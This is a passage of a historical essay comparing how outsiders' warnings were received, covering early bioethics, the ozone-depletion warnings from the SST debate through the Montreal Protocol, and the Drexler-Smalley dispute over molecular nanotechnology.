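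The British case therefore suggests that doctors can delay outsiders by keeping control of a subject, but only while politicians defer to them. Singapore is another counterexample to any general theory of a gap, because its government promoted bioethics in the 1990s largely to reassure foreign companies that the country was a safe place to invest in biomedicine.

The American half of Baker's argument has weaknesses too. The historian James Mohr, in the review *Robert Baker, Before Bioethics*, finds it largely persuasive but points out that Baker never makes clear who counts as "the profession" and says almost nothing about whether ordinary doctors followed formal codes. If most ignored them, the AMA's retreat in 1903 may have changed little in practice, though it would still have left judges and legislators with nobody to consult. Baker's later book, *Making Modern Medical Ethics*, gives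 much of the credit for modern medical ethics to dissenters and whistleblowers who challenged the medical establishment, so the outsiders did more than fill a gap the profession had left.

### Why doctors objected but gave way

Many doctors and scientists disliked the newcomers. At early Senate hearings, some played down the need for more ethical analysis and worried about interference from people outside medicine. Muehlhauser suggests that they also disliked the bioethicists' approach, which relied more on duties and rules than on results and was more cautious about new treatments. The physician Mark Siegler argued more convincingly that someone without clinical experience would miss much of what makes real cases hard, so doctors should do most of the teaching. Medical schools eventually drew on several disciplines, but the resentment has lasted. Guinan (2017) still complained that non-physicians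 had "usurped" the moral side of medical decisions.

Yet doctors never organised to exclude bioethicists as cryobiologists had excluded cryonicists, partly because the outsiders were useful to them. According to Mohr, Baker argues that bioethics lasted because its solutions worked. With a definition of brain death, doctors knew when they could turn off a ventilator, and informed consent gave them a procedure to follow and some legal protection. Bioethicists stressed these benefits themselves. Warnock promised that outside scrutiny would reassure the public that "no nameless horrors" were going on in laboratories, and so let researchers get on with their work.

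Bioethics could also recruit from outside the profession it challenged, drawing on philosophy, theology and law, where some scholars were eager for practical work. In Britain, cuts to university budgets from 1981 gave philosophers another reason to join, because they expected applied research to attract more money.

### Who paid for the questions

The same usefulness led critics to say that bioethicists served the institutions that paid them. Mohr writes that some would say the new rules let medicine "wriggle off the hook". *Bioethics as a Governance Practice* argues more generally that the way bioethics is organised and funded significantly affects what counts as bioethics.

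Callahan came to a similar view of the field he had helped found. In *Strategic Ambiguity*, Schütz (2023) compares Callahan's 1973 programme for bioethics with his later regrets. In 1973 Callahan advised colleagues to begin with the problems that scientists and doctors believed they had, even though they would probably be wrong about the real issues. He also called for shared principles that could produce quick answers. The field developed in both ways, but he disliked the result. He thought Beauchamp and Childress's principles cut short discussion of larger questions, such as what the new biology would do to society. Bioethicists worked instead on matters like better consent forms. Callahan admitted that the broader work had been harder to fund. In 1974, after two volumes, the Hastings Center closed the journal it had created for longer and more reflective essays.

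Theologians also lost influence. Camosy (2025), in *Proper care for the profoundly disabled*, argues that they invented the discipline and were then marginalised, often for ideological reasons. Callahan had once doubted that religion had a serious role, but he later thought the field had lost a source of energy for asking larger questions. All this is reasonable evidence that money and demand influenced which questions bioethicists studied, but not that a hospital or foundation paid for a particular answer.

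### Outsiders with doctorates

Most founders of bioethics came from outside medicine but had good credentials in another field. Callahan had a doctorate from Harvard, although according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Looking back*, academic life did not suit him and he had spent several years editing a Catholic magazine. Beauchamp and Childress were university scholars. Both centres also had a doctor among their founders: Gaylin was a psychiatrist, and André Hellegers, who started the Kennedy Institute, was an obstetrician. A senator who wanted an expert on ethics could therefore choose someone with a doctorate and a university post. Because nobody had to decide whether to trust a self-taught stranger, the success of bioethics is weak evidence of how such a person would have fared.

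Bioethicists also made moral claims, whereas Callendar and Robert Ettinger, the founder of cryonics, made empirical ones. Meteorologists could object that Callendar had left convection out of his calculation, but no measurement could disprove a patient's right to refuse treatment. The commission could adopt a rule on consent once its members found it reasonable, without waiting for specialists to settle a disputed fact.

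## Warnings about the ozone layer, 1970 to 1987

The dispute over the ozone layer depended on facts that scientists could measure, unlike most disputes in bioethics. Between 1970 and 1987, several scientists warned that exhaust from high-flying aircraft, and later the gases in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy ozone in the upper air. They were far better qualified than the steam engineer Guy Callendar, and most were outsiders only because they had made their names in another branch of science. One of them, James McDonald, also campaigned for serious research on UFOs.

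### How one atom destroys thousands of ozone molecules

Ozone is oxygen with three atoms in each molecule instead of the usual two. Most of it lies in the stratosphere, roughly 15 to 50 kilometres up, where it absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise cause more skin cancer and cataracts and damage crops. Sunlight creates ozone in two steps. Energetic ultraviolet light splits an ordinary oxygen molecule, and each freed atom joins another molecule:

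O₂ + ultraviolet light → O + O

O + O₂ → O₃

In 1930 the British scientist Sydney Chapman proposed that ozone disappears when it meets a free oxygen atom and the two turn back into ordinary oxygen:

O + O₃ → O₂ + O₂

In *The Nitrogen Oxides Controversy*, the chemist Harold Johnston (1981) recounts how Chapman's theory failed. In the 1950s, instruments on rockets measured the sun's ultraviolet light directly from above the atmosphere. With these measurements, Chapman's reactions implied three to four times as much ozone as the air contains, so something else had to be destroying ozone.

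The missing ingredient was a catalyst, a substance that speeds up a reaction and comes out of it unchanged. Chlorine is one example, and Finlayson-Pitts, Blake and Ravishankara (2022), in *F. Sherwood Rowland*, give its two steps:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Net result: O₃ + O → O₂ + O₂

The chlorine atom takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, then passes it to a free oxygen atom. The result is the same as in Chapman's slow reaction, but the chlorine can now react with another ozone molecule. It can repeat the cycle thousands of times before it forms a more stable compound, so a few parts per billion of a catalyst can affect the whole layer. Nitric oxide works the same way, with NO in place of Cl and NO₂ in place of ClO. Fragments of water molecules also destroy ozone, by slightly different steps.

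### McDonald and the little men

By 1971 the US government had spent nearly a billion dollars developing a supersonic transport (SST), an airliner that would fly faster than sound at 60,000 to 70,000 feet. Opponents complained mainly about its noise and cost. Ozone became an issue because a fleet of 500 SSTs would leave a lot of water vapour in the stratosphere, and the working theory in the late 1960s was that water caused most of the natural destruction of ozone.

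McDonald was well qualified to judge the danger. He had a doctorate in physics, was a professor of meteorology at the University of Arizona and had helped to run its Institute of Atmospheric Physics. But he also thought that scientists were neglecting good reports of UFOs, and that extraterrestrial visitors were the least unsatisfactory explanation for some of them. According to a 1975 dissertation on the website Project 1947, he refused in about 1960 to let his name appear on a statement about UFOs. He was in a dispute with the Air Force over missile sites at the time, and he expected it to use the statement to discredit him.

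In March 1971 McDonald testified against the SST before a House subcommittee. The House Appropriations Committee's record of the hearings, *Civil Supersonic Aircraft Development (SST)* (1971), places him among critics that included a former Secretary of the Interior, the Sierra Club and Friends of the Earth. McDonald argued that water vapour from the aircraft would thin the ozone layer and so cause more skin cancer. Silvio Conte, a congressman from Massachusetts, brought up the UFOs. According to later histories, Conte argued that a witness who predicted thousands of skin cancers should also have to defend the idea of little men flying around the sky.

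Thomas Pelly, whose district was in Seattle, near Boeing's factories, praised the hearings on 17 March, the day before the House voted. He said the "false issues" raised against the aircraft "were finally and completely laid to rest" (Congressional Record, *Proceedings and Debates of the 92d Congress, First Session*, 1971).

Others had made nearly the same claim as McDonald without being treated as he was. In May 1970 Russell Train, chairman of the White House's Council on Environmental Quality, told a congressional committee that 500 supersonic aircraft could raise the stratosphere's water content by 50 to 100% and that the water would destroy some of the ozone. *The Supersonic Transport*, a chapter of a 1974 book on scientists in politics, quotes a Senate aide who said that Train's testimony gave the "stamp of seriousness" to worries that people had dismissed as scare stories. Later in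 1970 a scientist at Boeing's research laboratory published a calculation that water from a large fleet would remove 3.8% of the ozone.

Train and McDonald made nearly the same claim, so the difference in their reception suggests that McDonald's association with UFOs made people less receptive to him. The comparison is imperfect because their audiences differed. Train spoke to a committee led by William Proxmire, the aircraft's chief opponent in the Senate, while McDonald appeared just before a close vote. McDonald also talked about cancer, which was more alarming than a percentage change in ozone and gave the aircraft's supporters more reason to attack him.

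Despite the ridicule, Congress withdrew its support for the SST that month. *The Supersonic Transport* concludes that it did so mainly because members had other priorities for the money. The appropriations law of 30 March, which the Eno Center for Transportation reproduces, continued funding for other transport programmes but not for the SST. McDonald's warning was therefore not decisive, and it might not have been even if he had never mentioned UFOs.

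The chemistry behind McDonald's warning was also uncertain, because nobody had measured how fast the water reactions went. In 1971 two chemists reported that a crucial reaction was at least 5,000 times slower than the theory required, which seemed to refute it. Later experiments showed that their figure was badly wrong, but that the reactions were still about ten times slower than required. A well-informed sceptic in 1971 could have doubted McDonald's forecast for reasons unrelated to UFOs.

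McDonald died in June 1971 and could not revise the argument as the chemistry changed. Despite the ridicule, scientists did not drop the subject of skin cancer. By the mid-1970s, stratosphere specialists were citing McDonald's 1971 work, along with about ten later studies, on the biological harm that ozone loss would cause.

### Johnston and the nitrogen oxides

On 18 March, the day the House voted, a government panel on the environmental effects of the SST began a two-day meeting in Boulder, Colorado. Harold Johnston attended. *Harold S. Johnston* (Somorjai, 2016) describes a career spent measuring how nitrogen oxides react. Johnston was dean of chemistry at Berkeley, had belonged to the National Academy of Sciences since 1965 and had no embarrassing outside interests, but he was new to research on the stratosphere.

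The meeting was mainly about water. Two scientists, Park and London, had also discussed nitrogen oxides, which jet engines produce too, and calculated that these would reduce ozone by 1.8%. Johnston noticed that they had used a value 10,000 times too large for the speed of a well-known reaction that leads to the creation of ozone. He repeated the calculation with the right value and the new measurement of the water reaction, and got a loss of 49%.

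Johnston then proposed that the panel regard nitrogen oxides as "potentially an important variable" in stratospheric chemistry. The panel voted against even this cautious motion, despite Johnston's eminence. An expert study had stated a year earlier that nitrogen oxides could be neglected, and he was asking the members to abandon that view because of a rough calculation made during the meeting.

Johnston had more success in print, with a paper in *Science* in August 1971 that set out the reactions and estimated the ozone loss under many different assumptions. For the same amount of exhaust, the estimates ranged from 3% to 50%, depending on how the exhaust spread through the stratosphere. Congress set up a large research programme in September, partly because of the paper and its publicity. In October 1972, Science News' *SST and the Ozone Layer* reported that a National Academy of Sciences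 panel had found Johnston's conclusions credible.

Johnston also framed the argument skilfully. In *The Bias of Science*, Brian Martin points out that Johnston presented nitrogen oxides as a greater threat than water vapour. Earlier authors had ignored nitrogen oxides because they thought them less important than water vapour, whose effect they considered small. Johnston's ranking, if correct, meant that the aircraft's defenders had to justify ignoring nitrogen oxides, before anyone had measured them properly in the stratosphere.

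The predictions changed several times over the next decade. Nitrogen oxides destroy ozone high up but help to create it lower down, where they take part in the reactions that cause smog. In the mid-1970s Johnston and a co-worker estimated that the change from one effect to the other occurs at about 13 kilometres. An aircraft's net effect on ozone therefore depends on where its exhaust goes and on the speeds of many reactions, and each new laboratory measurement could change the prediction. The last row of the table comes from a later history by Johnston, in *Topical Review of Stratospheric Aircraft and Global Ozone*.

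| Calculation | Exhaust gas | Effect on total ozone |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing Research Laboratory, 1970 | Water vapour | 3.8% loss |
| Park and London, March 1971 | Nitrogen oxides | 1.8% loss |
| Johnston's correction, March 1971 | Nitrogen oxides | 49% loss |
| Johnston's *Science* paper, August 1971 | Nitrogen oxides | 3% to 50% loss |
| Computer models, 1971 to 1976 | Nitrogen oxides | Loss |
| Computer models, 1977 to early 1980 | Nitrogen oxides | Gain |
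| Computer models from October 1980 | Nitrogen oxides | Loss |
| Livermore model of a newly proposed fleet, about 1990 | Nitrogen oxides | About 15% loss |

McDonald and Johnston both warned in 1971 that the same aircraft would harm the ozone layer, but they differ in too many ways for a comparison to be good evidence of how much McDonald's work on UFOs hurt his credibility. McDonald relied on reactions involving water, which soon looked doubtful, while Johnston relied on reactions he had spent his career measuring. McDonald spoke to politicians, who could gain by making him look foolish. Johnston spoke mainly to other scientists, who could check his arithmetic, and he lived to answer his critics. The contrast between McDonald and Train is better evidence.

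Johnston was also attacked, according to LitCharts' *Merchants of Doubt*, a study guide to Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway's history of industry campaigns against science. The research programme's full report in the mid-1970s found that supersonic fleets would significantly deplete ozone, but its summary emphasised that better aircraft in future would be safe. Major newspapers then criticised scientists such as Johnston and refused to print letters correcting the summary.

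### Lovelock's measurements and Rowland's calculation

James Lovelock, a British scientist and inventor, worked for himself and had no regular university post. He had built the electron capture detector, which could detect some gases at a few parts per trillion. In the early 1970s he used it to look for chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the stable gases that manufacturers put in spray cans and refrigerators. On a voyage to the Antarctic that he partly paid for, he found one CFC everywhere he sampled.

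Lovelock wanted to use CFCs to trace the movement of air, and in 1973 he wrote that their presence posed no conceivable hazard. When other scientists later argued that they were hazardous, he urged caution. An outsider who makes a new measurement may not be the one who gives the warning. In this case specialists gave it, and they came to disagree with Lovelock about what his data meant.

Sherwood Rowland heard about the atmospheric CFC measurements in 1972 at a meeting of the US Atomic Energy Commission, which funded his research. He had gone because a meteorologist on a train in Austria had told him that chemists and meteorologists should work together more. Rowland was an established chemist who had founded the chemistry department at the University of California, Irvine, but his first hundred or so papers were about "hot" atoms, the very energetic atoms that nuclear reactions produce.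 Mario Molina joined him at Irvine soon after finishing a doctorate at Berkeley. Rowland offered him several projects, and Molina chose to find out what eventually happens to CFCs.

Nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, so they accumulate and slowly drift upward. Once they are above most of the ozone, strong ultraviolet light splits them and releases chlorine atoms, which start the cycle described earlier. A London laboratory had already measured the rates of the two chlorine reactions, so Rowland and Molina could calculate the damage without new experiments. When Rowland's wife asked how the work was going, he told her it was going well but might mean the end of the world.

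Rowland and Molina sent their paper to *Nature* in January 1974, and the journal published it that June. Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone had already described the chlorine cycle at a conference in 1973, while studying exhaust from the planned Space Shuttle, but the Shuttle seemed too small a source of chlorine to matter. Rowland and Molina had found a source that industry was producing in large quantities.

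The CFC manufacturers fought the warning, and someone suggested that Rowland was a Soviet agent. According to Finlayson-Pitts and colleagues, he received few invitations to give seminars for almost a decade, and few graduate students or postdoctoral researchers applied to work with him. Many chemists were sceptical of the warning, and especially of his readiness to explain it to politicians and the public.

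McDonald's warning suffered because of his reputation. Rowland had an excellent reputation before his own warning damaged it. The damage did not ruin him. The National Academy of Sciences elected him in 1978, during the lean years, and the US Department of Energy funded some of his early work on CFCs. Rowland's friends also wrote the memoir. One was his student, and another took up atmospheric chemistry after hearing him lecture on CFCs. They were well placed to know the story but had little reason to play down how badly other chemists had treated him.

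In 1976 a report from the National Academy of Sciences supported the hypothesis but advised waiting up to two years before regulating, so that scientists could reduce the uncertainties. In 1978 the United States banned nearly all use of CFCs in spray cans. Scientists had not yet detected any loss of ozone, because natural variation between years, between places and over the solar cycle hid a change of a few per cent. The government acted on a calculation, supported by laboratory measurements and an official panel. The ban was easier because manufacturers could put other gases in spray cans fairly cheaply. They continued to use CFCs in refrigerators and air conditioners.

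### Farman and the ozone hole

The proof came from an unfashionable measurement programme. Joseph Farman joined the organisation that became the British Antarctic Survey in 1956, as a recent Cambridge graduate. The American Institute of Physics' *Oral history interview with Joseph Farman* (1999) mentions that he had worked on guided missiles. He seems never to have taken a doctorate, but he was a professional scientist in a government laboratory, and by the early 1980s he had been responsible for Antarctic ozone readings for about 25 years.

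Bend Bulletin's *Farman discovered hole in ozone layer* (2013) describes Joseph Farman's work as "at times officially derided". According to The Week's *Joseph Farman, 1930–2013*, one superior asked why he bothered when satellites were collecting the data automatically. His ground instruments then showed that ozone was falling sharply each Antarctic spring. Farman and his colleagues Brian Gardiner and Jon Shanklin delayed publication until they were sure of the readings.

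By Farman's account, the chemical company ICI obtained the paper before it appeared and told him not to publish because it was not science. ICI made CFCs and had a commercial interest in protecting them, and its objection was boundary-work. Farman agreed that the paper proved nothing yet, but believed it showed the first real effect of CFCs. *Nature* published it on 16 May 1985. Spring ozone over the Survey's station at Halley had fallen by between a third and a half.

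NASA's software marked very low satellite ozone readings as suspect but did not throw them away, contrary to a common story about why NASA missed the hole. In 1984, NASA scientists noticed a large group of these marked values and compared them with readings from the American station at the South Pole, which showed normal ozone but later turned out to be wrong. The scientists were still working on the problem when Farman's paper came out.

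Once Farman had given people a reason to believe the satellite data, the data also showed how large the hole was. The Week credits Farman's instruments with revealing a hole the size of the United States, but they could not have shown its size because an instrument on the ground measures only the air above it.

In 1984, before Farman's report, the Japanese scientist Shigeru Chubachi presented unusually low spring ozone readings from another Antarctic station, but they attracted little attention. Both men were professionals at national polar programmes, so a difference in standing is a weak explanation for the different reception. Chubachi had only about a year of observations, which could have reflected a freak season, while Farman had a record going back to the 1950s and also offered a cause.

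### What persuaded people

Johnston, Rowland and Farman had enough standing to get access to journals, money, laboratories and congressional committees, but it did not win them the scientific argument. It is hard to imagine a self-taught amateur being invited to Boulder to correct a rate coefficient. Yet Johnston, a dean and Academy member, lost a vote to a panel that was wrong, and Rowland lost invitations although the chemical reactions he described were right. Farman, who had less formal standing than either, changed the debate with one paper.

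Laboratory and field measurements persuaded scientists, but the results sometimes conflicted. Between 1977 and 1980, the best available chemistry implied that supersonic aircraft would increase ozone, which reversed the earlier prediction, and later results reversed it again. The argument about chlorine also needed revision. Models from the early 1980s predicted an ozone loss of 5% to 15% over the middle latitudes by 2050 if emissions grew greatly, but none predicted that much of the ozone over Antarctica would disappear every spring.

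Susan Solomon, an American atmospheric chemist, worked with Rowland and others on the missing step. In the very cold Antarctic winter, thin clouds form in the stratosphere. Chlorine held in stable, harmless compounds reacts on the surfaces of the cloud particles and changes into forms that sunlight can turn into free chlorine atoms. When the sun returns in spring, the chlorine destroys ozone very quickly. Expeditions to the Antarctic in 1986 and 1987 confirmed that chlorine was responsible for the ozone loss.

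Official panels mattered most to governments. Members of Congress could not judge the speed of a chemical reaction, but they could act on an Academy report. Panels were slower than the best individual scientists and sometimes wrong, as in Boulder. But the Academy's panels of 1972 and 1976 helped Johnston, Rowland and Molina as an eminent sponsor might help a less established founder, by letting officials rely on a group of experts instead of one person's frightening calculation.

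### Recruits, money and the Montreal Protocol

McDonald entered the ozone debate only in the last year or so of his life and left no group of students working on it. Johnston supervised more than 40 doctoral students. One of them, John Birks, had thought air pollution too complicated to study but went on to spend his whole career on atmospheric chemistry. Solomon, who later explained the ozone hole, did graduate research under Johnston and Paul Crutzen, who in 1970 was the first to show that nitrogen oxides could control natural ozone.

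Rowland attracted fewer recruits than a chemist of his rank would expect, but those who came were good. Molina later shared a Nobel Prize with him. Neil Harris, whom Brysse interviewed about the history of the subject (*Neil Harris*, 2009), studied with Rowland at Irvine and went on to the European unit that coordinated ozone research. Atmospheric research grew rapidly in the decade after 1974, so any damage to Rowland's recruitment did not spread to the field. Young chemists could work on ozone without joining his group or endorsing anything he told Congress.

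The US government funded stratospheric research early and on a large scale. A research programme that Congress set up in 1971 paid for the first measurements of nitrogen oxides in the stratosphere, and its scientists worked out that chlorine destroys ozone. When the programme ended in 1975, NASA and other agencies continued the work. Johnston argued that the government had a duty to pay for research into the SST's effects because it was the aircraft's main promoter.

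Policymakers adopted most of the scientists' arguments, though not always with credit to them or for the reasons they had hoped. Johnston's *Science* paper came out months after Congress had stopped the American SST. Somorjai says the paper had little effect on plans for such aircraft, but values it for making the first powerful case that people could damage the ozone layer worldwide. Rowland and Molina's work led much more directly to the American ban on CFCs in spray cans.

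Obituaries and institutions often credit Farman with the international treaty, which is more than the dates support. The British Antarctic Survey's *Tributes to ozone hole expert* (2013) states that his team's results "led to the initiation of the Montreal Protocol". But in March 1985, two months before the paper appeared, governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate on protecting the ozone layer. The hole made the danger visible to the public and gave the negotiators a reason to hurry.

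Twenty-four countries signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, according to Modern Building Services' *Scientist whose work led to phase out of CFCs dies*. About two weeks later, the leaders of that year's Antarctic expedition announced their strongest evidence that chlorine was causing the ozone hole. The first version of the protocol required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century, and later amendments turned the cut into a complete phase-out.

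## Eric Drexler and molecular nanotechnology, 1986 to 2006

In his popular book *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer Eric Drexler proposed a new kind of manufacturing and argued that it could end life on Earth if society was unprepared. Unlike the ozone chemists, who warned about gases that factories were already producing, Drexler warned about machines that nobody knew how to build, and he wanted people to build them.

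As a student at MIT in the 1970s, Drexler had worked for Gerard O'Neill, a physicist who designed space colonies. The historian Patrick McCray, who tells their story in *The Visioneers* (2012), calls such people "visioneers". In *California Dreamin'*, he explains that they imagined a transformed society, as futurists do, but based it on detailed engineering studies.

### Machines that place molecules

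Chemists usually mix substances and let the molecules collide at random. Drexler proposed a device, which he called an assembler, that would press a reactive molecule against a chosen spot on a larger structure so that it bonded there. A computer would direct a long series of these steps to build an object to a plan that specified every atom.

Living cells already contain machines that do something similar. A ribosome, for example, joins amino acids into proteins by following genetic instructions. In a 1981 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Drexler argued that engineers could learn to design new proteins, use them as simple machines, and then use those machines to build better ones.

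Drexler expected such machines to be extremely productive. If a moving part is a million times smaller but travels at the same speed, it can repeat its motion a million times as often, so a factory made of such parts could produce a million times as much for its weight. An assembler could also build another assembler. If copying took an hour, for example, one machine could become more than 10³⁰ in 100 hours, provided the raw materials lasted.

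Drexler warned that self-replicating machines could escape, feed on ordinary matter and consume everything alive, an outcome he called "gray goo". He thought someone would inevitably develop the technology, so instead of stopping research, the United States and its allies should develop it first and prepare for its misuse. In 1986 he and his wife, Christine Peterson, founded the Foresight Institute in California to promote the technology's benefits and reduce its dangers.

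### The book before the doctorate

Drexler had published a short technical paper before the book, but he did not publish the full technical case until 1992, in *Nanosystems*, a book of calculations based on the thesis for his 1991 MIT doctorate. For about six years, scientists who wanted to check the proposal had little to work from except the first book, which was written for general readers. During that time Drexler lectured widely, taught a course at Stanford in 1988 and held the first Foresight conference in 1989. When a magazine printed a critique by the journalist Garfinkel (1990) with Drexler's reply, its editor remarked that public discussion had until then included no criticism of whether the science could work.

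The doctorate did less for Drexler's standing among chemists than a doctorate normally would. It was in molecular nanotechnology, a subject he had largely defined himself, and his supervisor, Marvin Minsky, was an expert on artificial intelligence. The Association of American Publishers gave *Nanosystems* its 1992 award for the best book in computer science, not in chemistry or engineering. Politicians were more welcoming. In June 1992 Drexler told a Senate hearing led by Al Gore that nanotechnology could make manufacturing cleaner, and Gore was enthusiastic.

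Many scientists were scornful. The chemist David Jones, reviewing a popular book on nanotechnology, compared the field to an exhibit in a "freak-show" of technological optimism (quoted in McCray, *Will Small be Beautiful?*, 2005). Others complained that its promoters were using up political goodwill that laboratory scientists had earned.

But relations improved during the 1990s. MIT Technology Review's *Moses of the Nanoworld* (1999) described Foresight's November 1998 conference as a success with mainstream researchers. The keynote speaker was Steven Chu, who had won the Nobel Prize in Physics the year before. A group of federal agencies held a forum alongside the conference. Richard Smalley, who later became Drexler's main opponent, had given keynote talks at Foresight conferences in 1995 and 1997.

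### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Smalley was a chemist at Rice University who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes, hollow carbon molecules. He also campaigned for a national nanotechnology programme. In September 2001 he published *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots* in Scientific American. According to its subheading, Drexler's tiny robots would "never" arrive.

Smalley argued that a machine would need several fingers to control a reaction, because it would have to control the atoms around the reaction site as well as the one it was adding. He said the fingers would be too fat to fit into the space, because they are themselves made of atoms, and too sticky, because an atom would bond to a finger and not come off.

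Drexler answered in two open letters in 2003. Smalley did not respond to the first, and in the second Drexler complained that Smalley's words had been "remarkably effective in changing how this issue is perceived" (Salon, 2003). That December the magazine *Chemical & Engineering News* printed the first letter and three more, introduced by Baum (2003) in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*.

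In the first letter, Drexler denied that an assembler would need such fingers. He said it would position whole molecules, whose atoms are already bonded to one another, as enzymes and ribosomes do without fingers. He concluded that Smalley was attacking a design that nobody had proposed.

Smalley replied that using whole molecules made the problem worse, because each one contains several atoms that could go astray. He accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry. But he argued that enzymes work only in water and cannot make steel or a silicon crystal, so an assembler that depended on them could never build a radio or a laser. He said that one that worked without water would need a kind of chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries", and he asked Drexler to describe it. He also asked where the enzymes would come from and how the machine would correct its errors.

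Drexler then described a factory without enzymes or roaming robots. Conveyors would carry molecules to mechanical arms, which would press them together. This would prevent most unwanted reactions, because the molecules involved would never meet. If a step still gave the wrong product, the designer could change the molecules or their positions, or choose a different product. He pointed out that chemists already made diamond from vapour, without water. Spare parts and computer control would deal with errors. According to his calculations in *Nanosystems*, a device could perform millions of steps a second as reliably as a computer switches its circuits.

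In the last letter, Smalley agreed that pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but thought it would usually be the wrong one. He argued that all the atoms involved have to move along a particular path, and a mechanical arm controls only a few of their movements. Other atoms would have to surround the molecules and guide them, as an enzyme does, and he thought this required a liquid. He had never seen a convincing argument that more than "a very, very short list" of reactions would work without such help.

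The two men disagreed mainly about the length of that list, and neither settled the question. Drexler had calculations and a diagram of one reaction, in which a tool deposits carbon by inserting a molecule, twisting it and pulling away. He had no experiment showing that it worked and no set of reactions sufficient to build a second assembler. He gave only an outline of how to make the first tools. His comparison with enzymes had also raised questions about water, which he dismissed.

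Smalley did not address the calculations in *Nanosystems* or show that only an enzyme in a liquid could guide a reaction. He was also wrong that enzymes need to be in water, because chemists had been using some in organic solvents since the 1980s. He treated Drexler's failure to supply a working strategy as a tacit admission that the idea could not work, which does not follow.

The best-known experiment of the period did not help much either. In 1989, IBM researchers used a microscope tip to spell the company's name with 35 xenon atoms, showing that a machine can put individual atoms where an engineer wants them. But xenon hardly bonds with anything, and the surface was close to absolute zero, so the experiment barely tested the sticky fingers problem.

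Drexler's supporters thought he had won. Foresight Institute (2003) published a statement by an allied group, the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which concluded that Smalley had failed to show why the idea could not work. *The Drexler-Smalley Debate*, a philosophical study, suggests the two talked past each other because they disagreed about the goals and methods of nanotechnology and even about what an assembler is.

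Kaplan and Radin (2011), in *Bounding an emerging technology*, partly blame the magazine, arguing that its staff helped turn a complicated set of uncertainties into two opposed camps. The format left little room for the view that assemblers might be possible but were far beyond the chemistry of 2003.

### The charge of frightening the public

Smalley ended by telling Drexler, "You and people around you have scared our children." He had recently spoken to about 700 school students near Houston and read 30 of their essays on nanotechnology. Nearly half of the essay writers assumed that self-copying robots were possible, and most were deeply worried about the future.

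By then other people were spreading the fear more widely than Drexler could. In April 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, argued in *Wired* that nanotechnology and other new technologies might wipe out humanity. Michael Crichton's novel *Prey*, about an escaped swarm of tiny machines, had a first printing of more than 1.5 million copies. *Rage against Self-replicating Machines* (Granqvist and Laurila, 2011), a study of how scientists and futurists competed to define the field, reports that scientists feared a public backlash like Europe's rejection of genetically modified food. The Stanford biophysicist Steven Block told *Science* that researchers needed to divorce themselves from "the lunatic fringe".

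The children's fears were irrelevant to whether assemblers could work. Drexler had frightened people for nothing if Smalley was right about the chemistry, but if Smalley was wrong, telling the public that the machines were impossible would discourage people from preparing for them, as Drexler complained.

### The National Nanotechnology Initiative

President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative, a federal research programme, in January 2000. Congress put it into law with an act that President Bush signed in December 2003, the month *Chemical & Engineering News* printed the letters. Some writers merge the two events, including Muehlhauser, who writes that Bush created the initiative in 2003. The initiative had already been funding research for about three years when the letters appeared, so the published debate cannot have caused Drexler's original exclusion, though Smalley's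 earlier campaigning may have contributed.

The initiative defined nanotechnology by size, as work on structures between 1 and 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre), so a chemist who studied very small particles counted as a nanotechnologist. Britain's National Physical Laboratory had offered grants on a similar definition in 1987, a year after *Engines of Creation*. Drexler said he had introduced the word "nanotechnology" in the mid-1980s, but it had appeared in the proceedings of a Japanese conference in 1974.

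By 2004 federal agencies were spending almost a billion dollars a year on nanotechnology, mostly on chemistry, physics and materials science. Foresight received no government money. A lobbyist told Granqvist and Laurila that physical scientists had worried about falling behind biomedical research, whose budget was doubling. The lobbyist said nanotechnology was a way to get Congress excited about their work. A physicist admitted that researchers seeking the money had hyped the subject "way beyond Drexler". The New Atlantis (2004) argued that politicians believed they were investing in molecular manufacturing as Drexler imagined it, rather than in products such as stain-resistant trousers.

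Foresight's members tried to keep a name of their own by switching to "molecular nanotechnology" and then "molecular manufacturing". Peterson complained in 1998 that "wannabes looking for funding" took over attractive terms, and she expected to have to keep changing names.

### The 2006 review and progress since

Drexler had repeatedly asked for an independent scientific review. The 2003 act required the National Research Council, which advised the US government on science, to study the feasibility of "molecular self-assembly", which was closer to what chemists already did. In its 2006 report, the council also considered Drexler's proposal. It did not call the proposal impossible, but concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict what reactions such systems could perform, how fast they would run or how many errors they would make. It recommended funding experiments that could connect the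 calculations to working demonstrations.

This verdict supported neither Smalley's claim that Drexler's machines would "never" be built nor Drexler's confidence in his calculations. Some years later, another article in The New Atlantis reported that no federal research money had gone to Drexler's kind of nanotechnology, not even for the basic experiments the council had called for.

In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Adam Marblestone on August 27, 2014* (2014), Marblestone, then a scientist at MIT, thought that known physics allowed some form of programmable, atomically precise manufacturing, but that many of Drexler's specific ideas might be wrong. Nobody was making a focused effort to achieve it, and he thought the most promising route was through biological molecules. Scientists have since made great progress on that route. David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry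 for designing new proteins, the first step in Drexler's 1981 plan. Researchers can also use microscope tips to place single atoms on some surfaces, but the process is slow, and nobody has built the factory Drexler described.

### Why the chemists kept the money

The simplest explanation is that the proposal came too early, which probably accounts for most of the lack of technical progress. According to Marblestone, scientists in 2003 still lacked the basic tools and knowledge for molecular manufacturing. A chemist with a three-year grant could make a new nanoparticle but not an assembler, no matter who had proposed the idea. Timing doesn't explain why the government paid for none of the modest experiments its own advisers recommended, or why scientists were so hostile.

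Muehlhauser's theory that publicity and disparaging scientists in neighbouring fields lead to exclusion fits the early scorn for Drexler better than the later break. Drexler made his sharpest public attack on Smalley in 2003, when the initiative had already excluded Drexler.

Competition for funds and fear of a backlash fit the timing better than Drexler's lack of credentials does. Eminent scientists were willing to speak at Foresight's conferences in the 1990s, when they had no large programme to protect. They turned openly against Drexler's ideas between about 1999 and 2003, as funding arrived and Joy's essay spread alarm. Drexler had better credentials by then than in 1986, so a lack of them cannot explain why relations got worse.

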